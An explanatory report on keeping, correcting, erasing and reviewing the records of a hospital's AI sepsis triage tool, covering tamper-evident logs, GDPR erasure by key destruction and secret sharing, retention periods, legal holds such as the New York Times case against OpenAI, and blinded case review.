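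*Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) describes the severe consequences for subpostmasters, with people held liable for money and others wrongly imprisoned. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that the Post Office's leaders should have known about Horizon's faults, yet prosecuted people while pretending its figures were never wrong. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024. The inquiry's chair made 19 urgent recommendations (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*, 2025). A year later, he wrote that he was still some months from finishing the other five volumes of his report (Williams, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026).

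### Unalterable storage or a full audit trail

Horizon's custodian had editable records and a poor account of who edited them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has tried two ways of preventing that combination. From 1997, its Rule 17a-4 required stockbrokers who kept records electronically to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC also gave brokers the option of editable storage, provided the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which someone can re-create the original of any changed or deleted record.

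Brokers told the SEC that they maintained write-once systems solely to comply with the old rule, and did their actual business on other systems. They were paying for a second set of records that their own staff rarely used. The audit-trail option lets them use one system for both business and compliance, and it doesn't tie them to a particular storage technology.

The same amendments relaxed an outside control on brokers' electronic records. Previously, a broker had to give an outside party access to the records, and that party promised to provide them to regulators if the broker didn't. Brokers objected that this access was a security risk. They may now have one of their own executives make the promise instead.

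For the triage tool, write-once storage would preserve the original temperature of 38.9 °C even if the hospital had designed its audit trail badly. An audit trail protects only what it captures, which can be very little, as with Fujitsu's logs from 2009 to 2015. But write-once storage makes it hard to comply with a lawful request to erase a record. A broker can also run either write-once storage or storage with an audit trail itself, so neither would satisfy the European Medicines Agency's rule unless somebody else held a copy or a check.

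### Correcting by addition

Whichever storage the hospital chooses, it can fix honest mistakes as clinical trials do, by adding a new entry and keeping the old one visible. If the temperature edit of 6 March were legitimate, the log would contain these two entries, whose numbers and details are invented for this example.

| Entry | Time and author | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8990 | 3 March, 01:51, ward nurse | Temperature 38.9 °C, taken at 01:50 | |
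| 9744 | 6 March, 10:20, ward manager | Entry 8990 should read 37.9 °C | Typing error; thermometer's memory attached |

Together, the entries show that the patient's temperature was 37.9 and that the tool used 38.9. Doctors need the right temperature to treat the patient, so their screen can show the corrected value with a mark beside it. Reviewers need a screen that shows the record as it stood at 02:14.

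Some entries shouldn't be corrected even though they look wrong. If the patient did have sepsis at 02:14, the family might ask the hospital to correct the 4% score. The score should stay because the entry accurately records what the tool produced, but the family can attach a statement that the score was a bad estimate.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepts that adding an entry is sometimes enough. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) allow a later entry to cancel an earlier one that remains in the chain. In other cases, the hospital must erase the wrong data, using the methods described below.

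Correcting a record by adding to it is unfair if only one side can add. From 2006 the Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections a year to its branches' accounts. A subpostmaster who disagreed had to telephone a helpline, and Horizon didn't record the dispute. According to figures Fraser cites, 23% of the disputed corrections relating to one bank, Santander, turned out to be wrong. If the hospital's staff can annotate the 02:14 record and the family can't, a later reader will see only one side of the argument.

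### Erasing data from a log that keeps everything

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. It doesn't cover people who have died, so suppose our patient survived and later asked the hospital to erase the record. The hospital could refuse if the law required it to keep the record or if it needed it for a legal claim. The same exceptions would apply if the nurse, whose actions are also in the record, asked for erasure. But those grounds eventually stop applying, and the hospital then has to remove an entry from a log designed to reveal any removal.

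The EDPB adopted the final version of its guidelines on blockchains in July 2026. Parts of them don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that handles personal data. A hospital's hash-chained log raises much the same problem as a blockchain. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. An organisation that hasn't planned for deletion may have to delete the entire chain. The chain's lifetime is not automatically an acceptable retention period.

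Its main advice is to keep personal data off the chain. The hospital would store the record in an ordinary database and put only a hash in the log. If it later deletes the record and keeps the hash, the rest of the log can still be verified. In the toy tree from the previous section, our patient's 4% had the hash 12. The hospital can delete the 4%, keep the 12, and still compute the root of 80 needed to check the other three patients' records.

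Unfortunately, the 12 gives the score away. The toy rule multiplies the score by 3, and 4 is the only whole number from 0 to 99 that produces 12. Real hashes are impossible to reverse in practice, but someone can still guess an input and check whether it matches. Suppose an entry contains only a patient number with a million possible values, a score from 0% to 100%, and the minute of the day. The number of possible entries is

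1,000,000 × 101 × 1,440 ≈ 145 billion

A computer that tests a billion hashes a second would get through all of them in about two and a half minutes.

The usual defence is a salt, a long random number that the software combines with the data before hashing. With a toy salt of 58, the rule for combining two numbers gives 7 × 58 + 3 × 4 = 418, which reduces to 18. If the hospital deletes both the score and the salt, an outsider who sees the 18 can't tell what the score was. It could have been 4% with a salt of 58, or 12% with a salt of 26, since 7 × 26 + 3 × 12 = 218 also reduces to 18. Every score from 0% to 99% gives 18 with some salt.

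Under the toy rule, the hospital could lie by claiming that the salt had been 26 all along and the score 12%. A cryptographic commitment is designed to prevent this. It reveals nothing about the hidden value, and whoever made it can't, in practice, open it later to show a different value. The EDPB notes that the strongest kind of commitment is useless to anyone once the original data and the secret used to make it are gone.

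The EDPB still treats a salted hash as personal data, and generally considers an unsalted one insufficient on a public blockchain. It presents salted or keyed hashes as a way to reduce risk, but elsewhere advises against putting plain, encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. These two passages are hard to reconcile fully. The cautious choice for the hospital is to keep even the individual salted hashes in its own database, where it can delete them if it has to, and to give witnesses only the hourly roots. Each root combines hundreds of records, so it would be much harder to link to one patient.

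### Destroying the key

Erasing a record requires deleting every copy of it. The exclusive-control rule makes this harder because it is designed to give other people copies. Backups may be kept in several buildings, and write-once storage may not allow deletion at all.

The hospital can get around this by encrypting each record with a separate key before making any copies. To erase a record, it destroys that record's key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. The EDPB describes this method but attaches conditions. Encrypted personal data are still personal data, and somebody may have leaked or copied the key before it was destroyed. Someone may also later break the encryption, so the hospital shouldn't keep the copies indefinitely.

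Suppose the hospital destroys the key and the salt for the 02:14 record. The table shows what would be left.

| Part of the record | After the erasure |
|---|---|
| Measurements, notes and screen data | Unreadable in every copy |
| The 4% and the nurse's response | Unreadable in every copy |
| Salted hash | Still in the log, but nobody can match it to the data |
| Entry number, 9021 | Still there, so the log has no unexplained gap |
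| Hourly root and witnesses' signatures | Unchanged, and still prove the other patients' records |
| Model version and alarm threshold for March | Still in the shared configuration files |
| Erasure entry | New: the date, the legal ground and who approved it |

The EDPB describes a similar result for blockchains, in which a transaction loses all its meaning but stays in place so that people can verify the other transactions. Destroying this key doesn't affect the same facts in the patient's chart, so the hospital would also have to erase those or justify keeping them.

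A reviewer could establish from these remains that the tool made a decision, but not whether the decision was reasonable. *Auditable Agents* treats an assessment as undecidable when a required field is missing, and here almost all of them are. This is the intended result when the patient has asked for erasure and the law allows it. But if the hospital alone holds the key, it can erase a record that would have embarrassed it in the same way. The independent archive's copy would be useless without the key, so the hospital would have regained exclusive control of the record.

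The permissions table therefore gives the key to an outsider, but an outsider can also lose a key, or come under pressure. A safer approach is to split it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method based on a simple fact about straight lines, which is that two points determine a line and one point doesn't. Suppose the key is 20. The hospital draws a line that starts at a height of 20 and rises by 5 at each step, so its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 25, 30 and 35. It gives one of these numbers to each of three holders. Any two of them can work out the line and follow it back to 20. (Real versions use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.)

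If reading a record takes *k* of *n* shares, then erasing it for good takes

*n* − *k* + 1

holders, because that is how many have to destroy their shares before fewer than *k* are left. With two shares needed out of three, it takes two holders to read the record and two to erase it. If the hospital required all three shares for reading, any one holder could destroy the record alone. If one share were enough, any holder could read it alone, but all three would have to agree to erase it.

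The hospital, a regulator and a patient-safety body could each hold a share of the key. Staff would use the chart for everyday care, so the holders would need to combine their shares only for a review. The software would have to delete the complete key after splitting it, because a hospital that kept a copy could read the record at any time, even after it was supposed to have been erased.

Before destroying their shares, the holders should confirm that the request came from the patient and check whether a court order, complaint or open review requires the record. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to respond, which leaves time for these checks. Reviewers can't tell from an unreadable record why it was erased, so they will have to rely on the erasure entry and the request behind it.

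## Deciding how long to keep records and which to delete first

The hospital will delete most of the triage tool's records because they reached a set age or a disk filled up, and few because a patient asked for erasure. It therefore has to choose a retention period, which is how long it keeps a record, and eviction rules, which set out which records to delete. It has to do this before it knows which of its 3.5 million scores a year someone will question.

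### Minimum periods in law

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply, both the company that provides the system and deployers such as the hospital will have to keep logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The provider's duty is in Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and the deployer's is in Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*). This year's amendments seem to have left this period unchanged. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists eight main changes, and none concerns log retention.

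Six months is therefore the minimum. If a tool's mistakes usually surface after a year, the wording about purpose arguably calls for a longer period, although the Act gives no method for calculating it. Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the triage logs are on the vendor's servers and the hospital can't access them, the hospital may have no duty to keep them.

Other fields have chosen very different periods.

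| Records | Minimum period | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk AI systems in the EU | 6 months | Not stated, but presumably when the system writes the log |
| Employment records in California, including automated-decision data | 4 years | When the employer makes the record or takes the personnel action, whichever is later |
| A drug investigator's trial records in the US | 2 years | When the FDA approves the drug, or when the investigation ends without approval |
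| The main file of a clinical trial in the EU | 25 years | When the trial ends |

The retention periods for trial records are long because a drug can stay on sale for decades, and doubts about its trial can arise at any time. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced the employment rule, which took effect on 1 October 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the regulations cover software that helps people make recruitment, hiring and promotion decisions. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and may take years to learn that the software also rejected others like them.

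When a retention period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. If a Californian employer's software scores an applicant in January and the employer rejects them in June, the four-year retention period starts in June. A hospital could start the period when the patient leaves or dies, so that a long stay doesn't use it up.

### How long AI companies keep prompts

If the part of the tool that reads nursing notes runs on an AI company's servers, the company receives the notes, but it almost certainly won't still have them for the reviewers after 14 months.

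| Service | Ordinary prompts and responses | Content flagged as possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days by default | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Anthropic's API | Deleted within 30 days, but kept for at least 30 on its most capable models | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period given |
| Google Cloud | Up to 30 days for models it classes as frontier or "Advanced AI" | Up to 90 days for prompts to its other models |

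The figures come from the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *Your data*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. There are many exceptions. For example, some Google Cloud customers are exempt from having flagged prompts logged. Some functions also store data until the customer deletes it, so how long the nursing notes are kept could depend on which function a programmer used. These functions include OpenAI's conversation storage and, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic's managed agents.

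The companies chose these periods to catch misuse, so they keep flagged material longest. A nursing note about a feverish patient wouldn't look like misuse, even if the model misread it, so the company would delete it on the ordinary schedule.

Some customers want their provider to keep nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers zero data retention, which means they don't store prompts or responses after answering. In summer 2026, the two companies disagreed about whether this is safe for their strongest models. Anthropic requires that data from those models be kept for 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk.

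OpenAI accepts that some dangers appear only across multiple requests but thinks it can find them another way. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns while the content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity that the software flagged. Anthropic has since announced a system that can also keep monitoring data in the customer's cloud, and it offers some customers temporary zero retention in the meantime, so the two companies' positions are closer than they were in August.

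With zero retention at the AI company, the hospital can still save its own copy, but it gives up a second copy held by the company. Reviewers could have compared the two, though only for 30 days. OpenAI's compliance logs for business customers also last 30 days, and OpenAI tells customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously.

### How long problems take to come to light

How long to keep a record depends on the delay between the decision and the first serious question about it, because the record is only useful to a review if it still exists then. In the triage case, the hospital knew about the death within two days, but 14 months passed before anyone opened a review.

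Suppose that half of all the questions that will ever arise do so within eight months. Suppose also that a question nobody has raised yet is equally likely to come up in any given month, however much time has passed. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of questions still to come halves every eight months. If the hospital keeps records for *T* months, the share of questions that arrive in time is

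1 − 2^(−*T*/8)

For six months, this is 1 − 2^(−0.75) ≈ 0.41. For 24 months, it is 1 − 2^(−3) ≈ 0.88.

| Retention period | Questions that arrive while the record exists |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% |
| 6 months | 41% |
| 12 months | 65% |
| 24 months | 88% |
| 36 months | 96% |
| 48 months | 98% |

If the hospital had kept records only for the AI Act's minimum period, it would have deleted the 02:14 record eight months before the review. It would also have deleted the record too early under a 12-month limit, while a 24-month limit would have left ten months to spare. Such a delay isn't unusual, since on these assumptions about 30% of questions take longer than 14 months to arise.

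The eight-month median is invented, and a hospital could easily underestimate its own. If it looks back at decisions it made a year ago, it can see only delays of up to a year. If the true median were eight months, the median of the delays it sees would be about four and a half months. A short retention period makes this worse, because people may not bother to complain about a decision when they hear that the record is gone.

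The median also gives little information about the slowest cases. Suppose half of all questions come from alert families and staff, with a median delay of three months, and the other half come from slow research into patterns, with a median delay of 32 months. The overall median is still eight months, but a 24-month limit now preserves the record in only 70% of cases, down from 88%. The slow questions may well be more important, since a pattern across many patients takes longer to notice than one suspicious death.

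### Reasons to delete sooner

The arithmetic above always makes a longer period look better because it leaves out the drawbacks of keeping records. There are several, although storage is a small one at 70 gigabytes a year.

A breach is more worrying because an intruder can take everything in the archive, so the harm grows with the archive's size. The triage tool's archive holds 1.75 million scores if records are kept for six months and 7 million if they are kept for 24. If the chance of a breach is 2% a year (another invented number), keeping records for the longer period raises the average number of scores exposed per year from 35,000 to 140,000.

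Almost no patients will ever question a score, but the hospital would keep details of all their illnesses in one more place in case they do. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires, and the AI Act's retention rules expressly give way to data protection law, so a hospital can't keep data just because it might be useful one day.

This objection is weaker for a hospital than for many organisations, because the hospital has to keep the patient's chart anyway and the chart holds most of the same facts. It is stronger for the data about staff, because three years of click times would give managers a detailed history of each nurse's speed. Nurses who know this may write less in the box for reasons, which would make the records less informative.

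One compromise is to keep different fields for different periods. The hospital could keep the measurements, versions and thresholds for three years, but replace the nurse's name with a code after six months. The outside key holder would keep the list that links codes to names and release a name only for a review. The hospital could also delete click times after six months, unless somebody had questioned the decision. The drawback is that reviewers at 14 months would no longer know how long the nurse had looked at the screen.

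For a tool like this one, three years seems a reasonable starting point for the main fields. Under the eight-month assumption, keeping records for a third year preserves the record in another 8% of cases. A fourth year would preserve it in less than 3% more, while adding as much data as each earlier year.

### Choosing what to delete first

An eviction rule can be very simple, but each kind loses something different.

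| Rule | How it works | What reviewers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed age | Deletes each record when it reaches, say, 24 months | Every case that comes to light later |
| Oldest first | Deletes the earliest records whenever space is needed | Slow cases, at a cut-off that keeps moving |
| Size limit | Caps the archive at, say, 100 gigabytes, usually with oldest first | Any assurance about how far back the records go |
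| Random sample | Keeps a share of records chosen by chance | Most individual cases |
| Risk tier | Deletes records of "low-risk" decisions sooner | Cases in which the rating itself was the mistake |

A size limit is the riskiest kind because it looks like a fixed period, but that period shrinks when the system writes records faster. At 20 kilobytes each, 100 gigabytes holds 5 million records. The triage tool writes 9,600 a day, so the archive covers about 17 months, which is enough for our review. If a software fault made the tool rescore all 400 patients every minute instead of every hour, it would write 576,000 records a day and push out all 17 months of history in less than nine days. Reviewers would lose the old records they need to see when the fault began.

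Deleting records by risk tier has the flaw described earlier in recording by risk. The record of the patient who scored 4% and died would be in the tier that the hospital deletes first.

### Cockpit voice recorders

For almost sixty years, cockpit voice recorders have recorded over their oldest sound when their memory is full. They capture the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and sounds such as alarms. The first ones, in 1966, held 30 minutes, and US rules later required two hours. This history appears in the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

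Two hours of recording is often enough after a crash, because the crash cuts the power and stops the recorder. After a near miss, the aircraft lands with its power on, so the recorder keeps running.

In July 2017 an Air Canada flight was cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco but lined up with the taxiway beside it, where four airliners were waiting. It came down to about 100 feet and passed over two of them before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the attempted landing. Investigators still found several safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of what the pilots had noticed or how they made their decisions.

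The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, asked in 2018 for recorders that hold 25 hours. In a letter to the regulator, the NTSB (2024) counted 33 other events in which the recorder had overwritten the evidence, either because the crew was slow to recognise that the event was serious or because the aircraft kept operating for more than two hours. At least 14 more investigations had lost evidence in the same way since the 2018 request, including those into seven dangerous mix-ups on runways in 2023 and the Alaska Airlines flight that suddenly lost cabin pressure over Oregon in January 2024.

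The technology for 25-hour recording was available by then, and European rules had required it on large new aircraft since 2021. The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder cost at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, and it estimated the total cost for new aircraft at $6.6 million a year.

Pilots objected, and 37 of the comments on the FAA's proposal raised privacy concerns. Some feared leaks, or that a recording of one incident would expose crews to scrutiny over earlier, unrelated flights. Others thought that pilots who worried about their employer listening would talk less freely, which could cause accidents. The FAA replied that its rules prevent it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences, and that the value to investigators outweighed those concerns. But it said it has no power over what an airline does with its own recorders, so its reply did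 not resolve the pilots' worry about their employer. A nurse whose hospital owns the triage log has the same worry.

The rule became final on 2 February 2026. The FAA's August notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, sets out the dates.

| Aircraft | When it needs 25 hours |
|---|---|
| In airline service, or an airliner type with 30 or more seats, built since 16 May 2025 | Now |
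| Other heavy aircraft (27,000 kg or more) with 29 or fewer seats | If built from 2 February 2027 |
| Other lighter aircraft that must carry a recorder | If built from 2 February 2029 |
| Airliners already in service | By 16 May 2030 |

The last row comes from a 2024 Act of Congress, which the FAA can enforce without writing another rule. NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* states that existing aircraft can stay at two hours, which is true of the FAA's rule but omits the Act. The NTSB wants the requirement to cover more of the existing fleet.

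Even a 25-hour recording helps only if someone recognises the problem within about a day and switches the recorder off. That can work for a near miss that other pilots and controllers saw, but nobody on the ward saw anything unusual at 02:14.

### Why records of bad outcomes aren't enough

The two-hour recorder tended to keep recordings of crashes and lose those of near misses. A hospital short of storage space might deliberately do something similar by keeping only the records of patients who came to harm.

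Suppose the tool gives 10,000 patients a 4% risk of sepsis and is perfectly calibrated, so about 400 of them develop it. If the hospital keeps only those 400 records, every archived patient with a 4% score had sepsis, and reviewers can't tell that the scores were accurate. The archive would look the same if the tool had given only 400 patients a 4% score and all of them had developed sepsis, in which case its scores would have been far too low.

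The missing records would also make it hard to find causes. Suppose the lactate result was pending for 300 of the 400 patients with sepsis and 7,200 of the 9,600 patients who stayed well. The share is three quarters in both groups, so the pending test made no visible difference. Without the records of the patients who stayed well, reviewers could not make that comparison and might conclude that the pending test had misled the tool.

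The hospital should therefore keep a random sample of records regardless of outcome, in addition to any that somebody questions. The software should randomly decide whether to include each record in the sample when it writes the record, so that nobody can include or exclude a particular patient after learning what happened. Ward staff shouldn't know which records it picked, in case they take more care over those.

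A sample of 100 patients with a 4% score would be too small for reviewers to tell a true rate of 4% from one of 8%. If the true rate were 4%, the sample would contain about four cases of sepsis, but chance could easily make that one or eight. In a sample of 1,000, the number would usually fall between 28 and 52, so reviewers could tell the two rates apart.

They also need to know why each record survived. Suppose the hospital keeps all 400 records of patients with sepsis and a tenth of the other 9,600, which is 960. A reviewer who simply counts would get

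400 / (400 + 960) ≈ 29%

and conclude that the tool had badly underestimated the risk. Each of the 960 stands for ten patients, so the correct calculation is

400 / (400 + 960 × 10) = 4%

Each record should have a label stating why it was kept and, if it was kept as part of the sample, its probability of being drawn.

Storing a tenth of all scores would take about 7 gigabytes a year, which costs very little. Finding out what happened to the patients would cost more, because following up 1,000 of them at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work. Keeping the sample also reduces patients' privacy, since the hospital would hold their data for years even though they never complained. Once someone has added the outcome, the hospital can remove the name and patient number from the sampled copy, though a detailed medical record may still identify the patient.

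### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation, and it overrides the ordinary deletion schedule. The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI led to an unusually broad hold.

The newspaper sued in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained models on its articles without paying. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in the court's later *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. If people who got newspaper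 articles out of ChatGPT tended to delete those chats, the remaining ones would make infringement look rarer than it was.

The order affected many people besides the two parties. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data including deleted chats* reports that it covered ChatGPT's free and most paid plans, along with API customers who had no zero-retention agreement. OpenAI normally deleted this material after 30 days. The programmer Simon Willison was alarmed that the order even covered supposedly temporary chats (*OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). A conversation about an illness that a user had deleted could now be kept for a copyright case. OpenAI called the order an "overreach" that put its users' privacy at risk, but within days the court refused to narrow it, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery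 Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

On 9 October the court approved an agreement between the two sides that released OpenAI from preserving newly deleted data from 26 September onward. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* notes that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, apart from conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to go on preserving the output of certain accounts. An update later that month to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) said that the newspaper was still demanding data from April to September. The demand probably starts in April because, under the 30-day rule, OpenAI would by mid-May already have deleted most of what users had discarded before April.

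The hospital can avoid a hold on that scale by placing a narrow one early. An unexpected death could trigger it automatically. A hold on 5 March would have saved the 02:14 record even under a six-month limit. But if the hospital holds only the records of patients who died, it will have nothing to compare them with. It should also hold the tool's other scores from the same week, which come to 67,200 records, or about 1.3 gigabytes.

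Each hold needs an owner and a date for reconsidering it. Otherwise holds accumulate, and the hospital ends up keeping everything without deciding to. The person who lifts a hold shouldn't be the one whose decision is under review.

### Signed deletions and shortened periods

When the system deletes records on schedule, it should add a log entry that accounts for the gap. The following invented entry assumes that the retention period was 24 months and nobody had placed a hold.

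| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deleted | Entries 8702 to 9305, 604 in all, from 3 March |
| Rule | Retention schedule, version 3: delete after 24 months |
| Time of deletion | 3 March two years later, 01:00 |
| Holds | Checked at 00:55; none on these entries |
| Left in place | Salted hashes and hourly roots |
| Approved and signed by | Records office and outside key holder |

The deletion entry goes into the same tamper-evident log, so the next root that the witnesses sign will cover it. A reviewer who looks for entry 9021 then learns that it existed and was deleted under a known rule. Without the deletion entry, the reviewer would have to consider tampering. If the vendor still has the record and its salt, reviewers can check that copy against the hash left in the log.

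A deletion can pass all these checks and still be a cover-up, because the custodian may have shortened the retention period first. Suppose the schedule keeps records for 24 months, and in January, ten months after the death, a manager cuts that to 12. In March the system deletes the 02:14 record, as the new schedule requires, and signs an accurate entry for the deletion. Nobody has altered a record or broken a rule, but the record is gone when the review opens in May.

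The manager may have had a good reason, such as a warning from the hospital's privacy officer. The deletion entry would be the same either way, so reviewers should ask who proposed the change, what that person knew about the death, and whether the hospital also shortened the period for other kinds of record. They can do this only if the log keeps every version of the schedule with its date, author and stated reason.

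A better safeguard is to apply a shorter period only to records made after the change. The 02:14 record would then be kept for its full 24 months, and the manager would gain nothing from the January cut. If the privacy officer thinks the old records must be deleted sooner, the outside key holder could approve that separately, after checking for complaints and open reviews.

The same safeguard has to cover indirect ways of shortening the retention period. An administrator could shorten it without changing the schedule, by halving the archive's size limit or moving a ward into a lower risk tier.

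## Reviewing a decision from its record

The review of the 02:14 decision opens in May, 14 months after the patient died. Suppose the hospital has kept the full record, witnesses hold the hourly roots, and the archive contains a random sample of other scores. The reviewers still need a way of working that limits how far the death can sway them. They could go through these steps in order:

1. Check that the record is intact and find its gaps.
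2. Have someone outside the review remove the outcome.
3. Reconstruct what was available at the time.
4. Write down a judgment.
5. Reveal the outcome.
6. Record any change of mind and the reason for it.
7. Compare the decision with similar ones that ended well.

The order of the steps matters because reviewers can't unlearn an outcome. Experiments support some of the steps, but others rest mainly on reasoning.

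### Checking the record

An editor who won't judge the decision should carry out the first three steps. The editor will almost certainly find out that the patient died, since the archive contains a legal hold from 5 March and a temperature edit from the day after.

The editor recomputes the hash of entry 9021, works up the tree to the 03:00 root, and compares that root with the witnesses' copies. To find gaps, the editor then looks for missing entry numbers, deletion entries and recorded outages, and checks the laboratory's own log for queries that aren't in the triage log.

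The editor should describe each gap and its possible causes before anyone judges the decision. Reviewers who already think the nurse was careless may read a gap as confirmation.

### Removing the outcome

Deleting every mention of the death from the hospital's incident report probably isn't enough to hide it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models different descriptions of the same emergency patients and asked for a diagnosis. The models were right 25.4% of the time using mainly what was on file at triage, 39.7% with summaries that another model had written from the later records, and 45.3% with the histories in the hospital's discharge summaries.

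Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version lowered all the scores but left the gaps almost unchanged. The later texts still contained telling details, such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut). Replacing the names with a placeholder was worse than deleting them, because a simple text classifier learned to use the placeholder as a clue.

A doctor may have been able to get some of the extra detail from the patient on arrival. The database has no bedside history written at that moment, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The readers were also AI models, and human reviewers may pick up fewer or different clues. Still, the editor should build the reviewers' file from entries made by 02:14 and leave out the incident report.

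The fact that a case is under review also suggests a bad outcome, because hospitals rarely investigate the care of patients who went home well. The editor could put the 02:14 file among nine others from the random sample and tell the reviewers only that some of the ten patients did well and some did badly. If three reviewers spend 15 minutes on each file, this takes seven and a half hours in total, which seems reasonable after an unexpected death but not for every complaint.

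The best evidence for hiding the outcome from reviewers comes from experiments like the one on Dutch doctors, whose approval of the care in one case fell by about half when they knew it had ended badly. But the doctors were judging short written cases, and the experiment can't show that blinded reviews of real deaths reach better conclusions.

### Reconstructing 02:14

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this step so they could test AI systems on 300 past cases. They divided each case into checkpoints, released test results only once a doctor could have known them, and removed the original doctors' opinions and plans. If nobody had performed a test, no result appeared, however useful it would have been.

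When the timing of a fact was uncertain, they released it at the latest plausible time, so that a mistake would withhold information instead of leaking it. This rule favours whoever made the decision. If faulty clocks leave it unclear whether the white cell result went out at 02:12 or 02:16, leaving it out helps the tool and its vendor. The reviewers could judge the decision first without the result and then with it, and report whether their judgement changes.

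The hospital needs two versions of the file, one showing what the nurse could see and one showing what the tool received. Reviewers should judge the nurse from the first version before they open the second.

Both versions should include the protocol and the 10% alarm threshold as they stood on 3 March. The protocol matters because the most common failure physicians found in Chen's cases was leaving out an urgent action. A reader is unlikely to notice such an omission in a log of what happened without knowing what should have happened.

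The editor should also avoid turning the entries into a story. Roese and Vohs conclude from earlier research that better stories produce more hindsight bias, because a coherent account makes the outcome seem inevitable. A plain list of timestamped entries is duller to read but probably biases reviewers less.

### Writing a judgment before learning more

Each reviewer now works alone and writes down how likely sepsis seemed, whether accepting routine care was reasonable, and which facts mattered most. It helps to rate the quality of the decision separately from the harm it could have done, as Chen's raters did, because a defensible decision can still be risky.

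Forensic scientists have a similar practice called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner who has seen a suspect's print may find its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. The examiner therefore records the mark's features before looking at the suspect's print, and documents any later changes to that record.

After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry found that examiners had partly reasoned backwards from his prints to the one from the scene. In an experiment published in 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years before, and said they were the prints from the Mayfield error. Three experts now said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the original answer.

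The experiment involved only five experts, and while it shows that misleading context can sway experts, it doesn't show that staged disclosure protects them. The hospital's task is easier in one respect, because a fingerprint examiner eventually has to look at the suspect's print, whereas a reviewer doesn't need to know how the patient fared to decide whether accepting 4% was reasonable.

### How many reviewers

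Reviewers often disagree even when they have the same file. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds whether each of the same 50 suspected errors carried a risk of moderate or severe harm. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low, though agreement may have been harder to reach than in a mixed set because every item was already a suspected error.

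An older study seems more encouraging. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) had 42 anaesthesiologists review 48 reports of accidents and found they agreed more than chance would explain on whether the care was appropriate and whether anyone had made an error. The result was highly significant (p < 0.0001), but with so many ratings, even modest agreement can produce a p-value that small.

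One reviewer's opinion is therefore a shaky basis for a verdict. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that a majority of three is right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

Having several reviewers vote is a modest improvement, but it depends on them making different mistakes. Three reviewers who all know that a patient died are likely to err in the same direction, and a vote can't correct a shared error.

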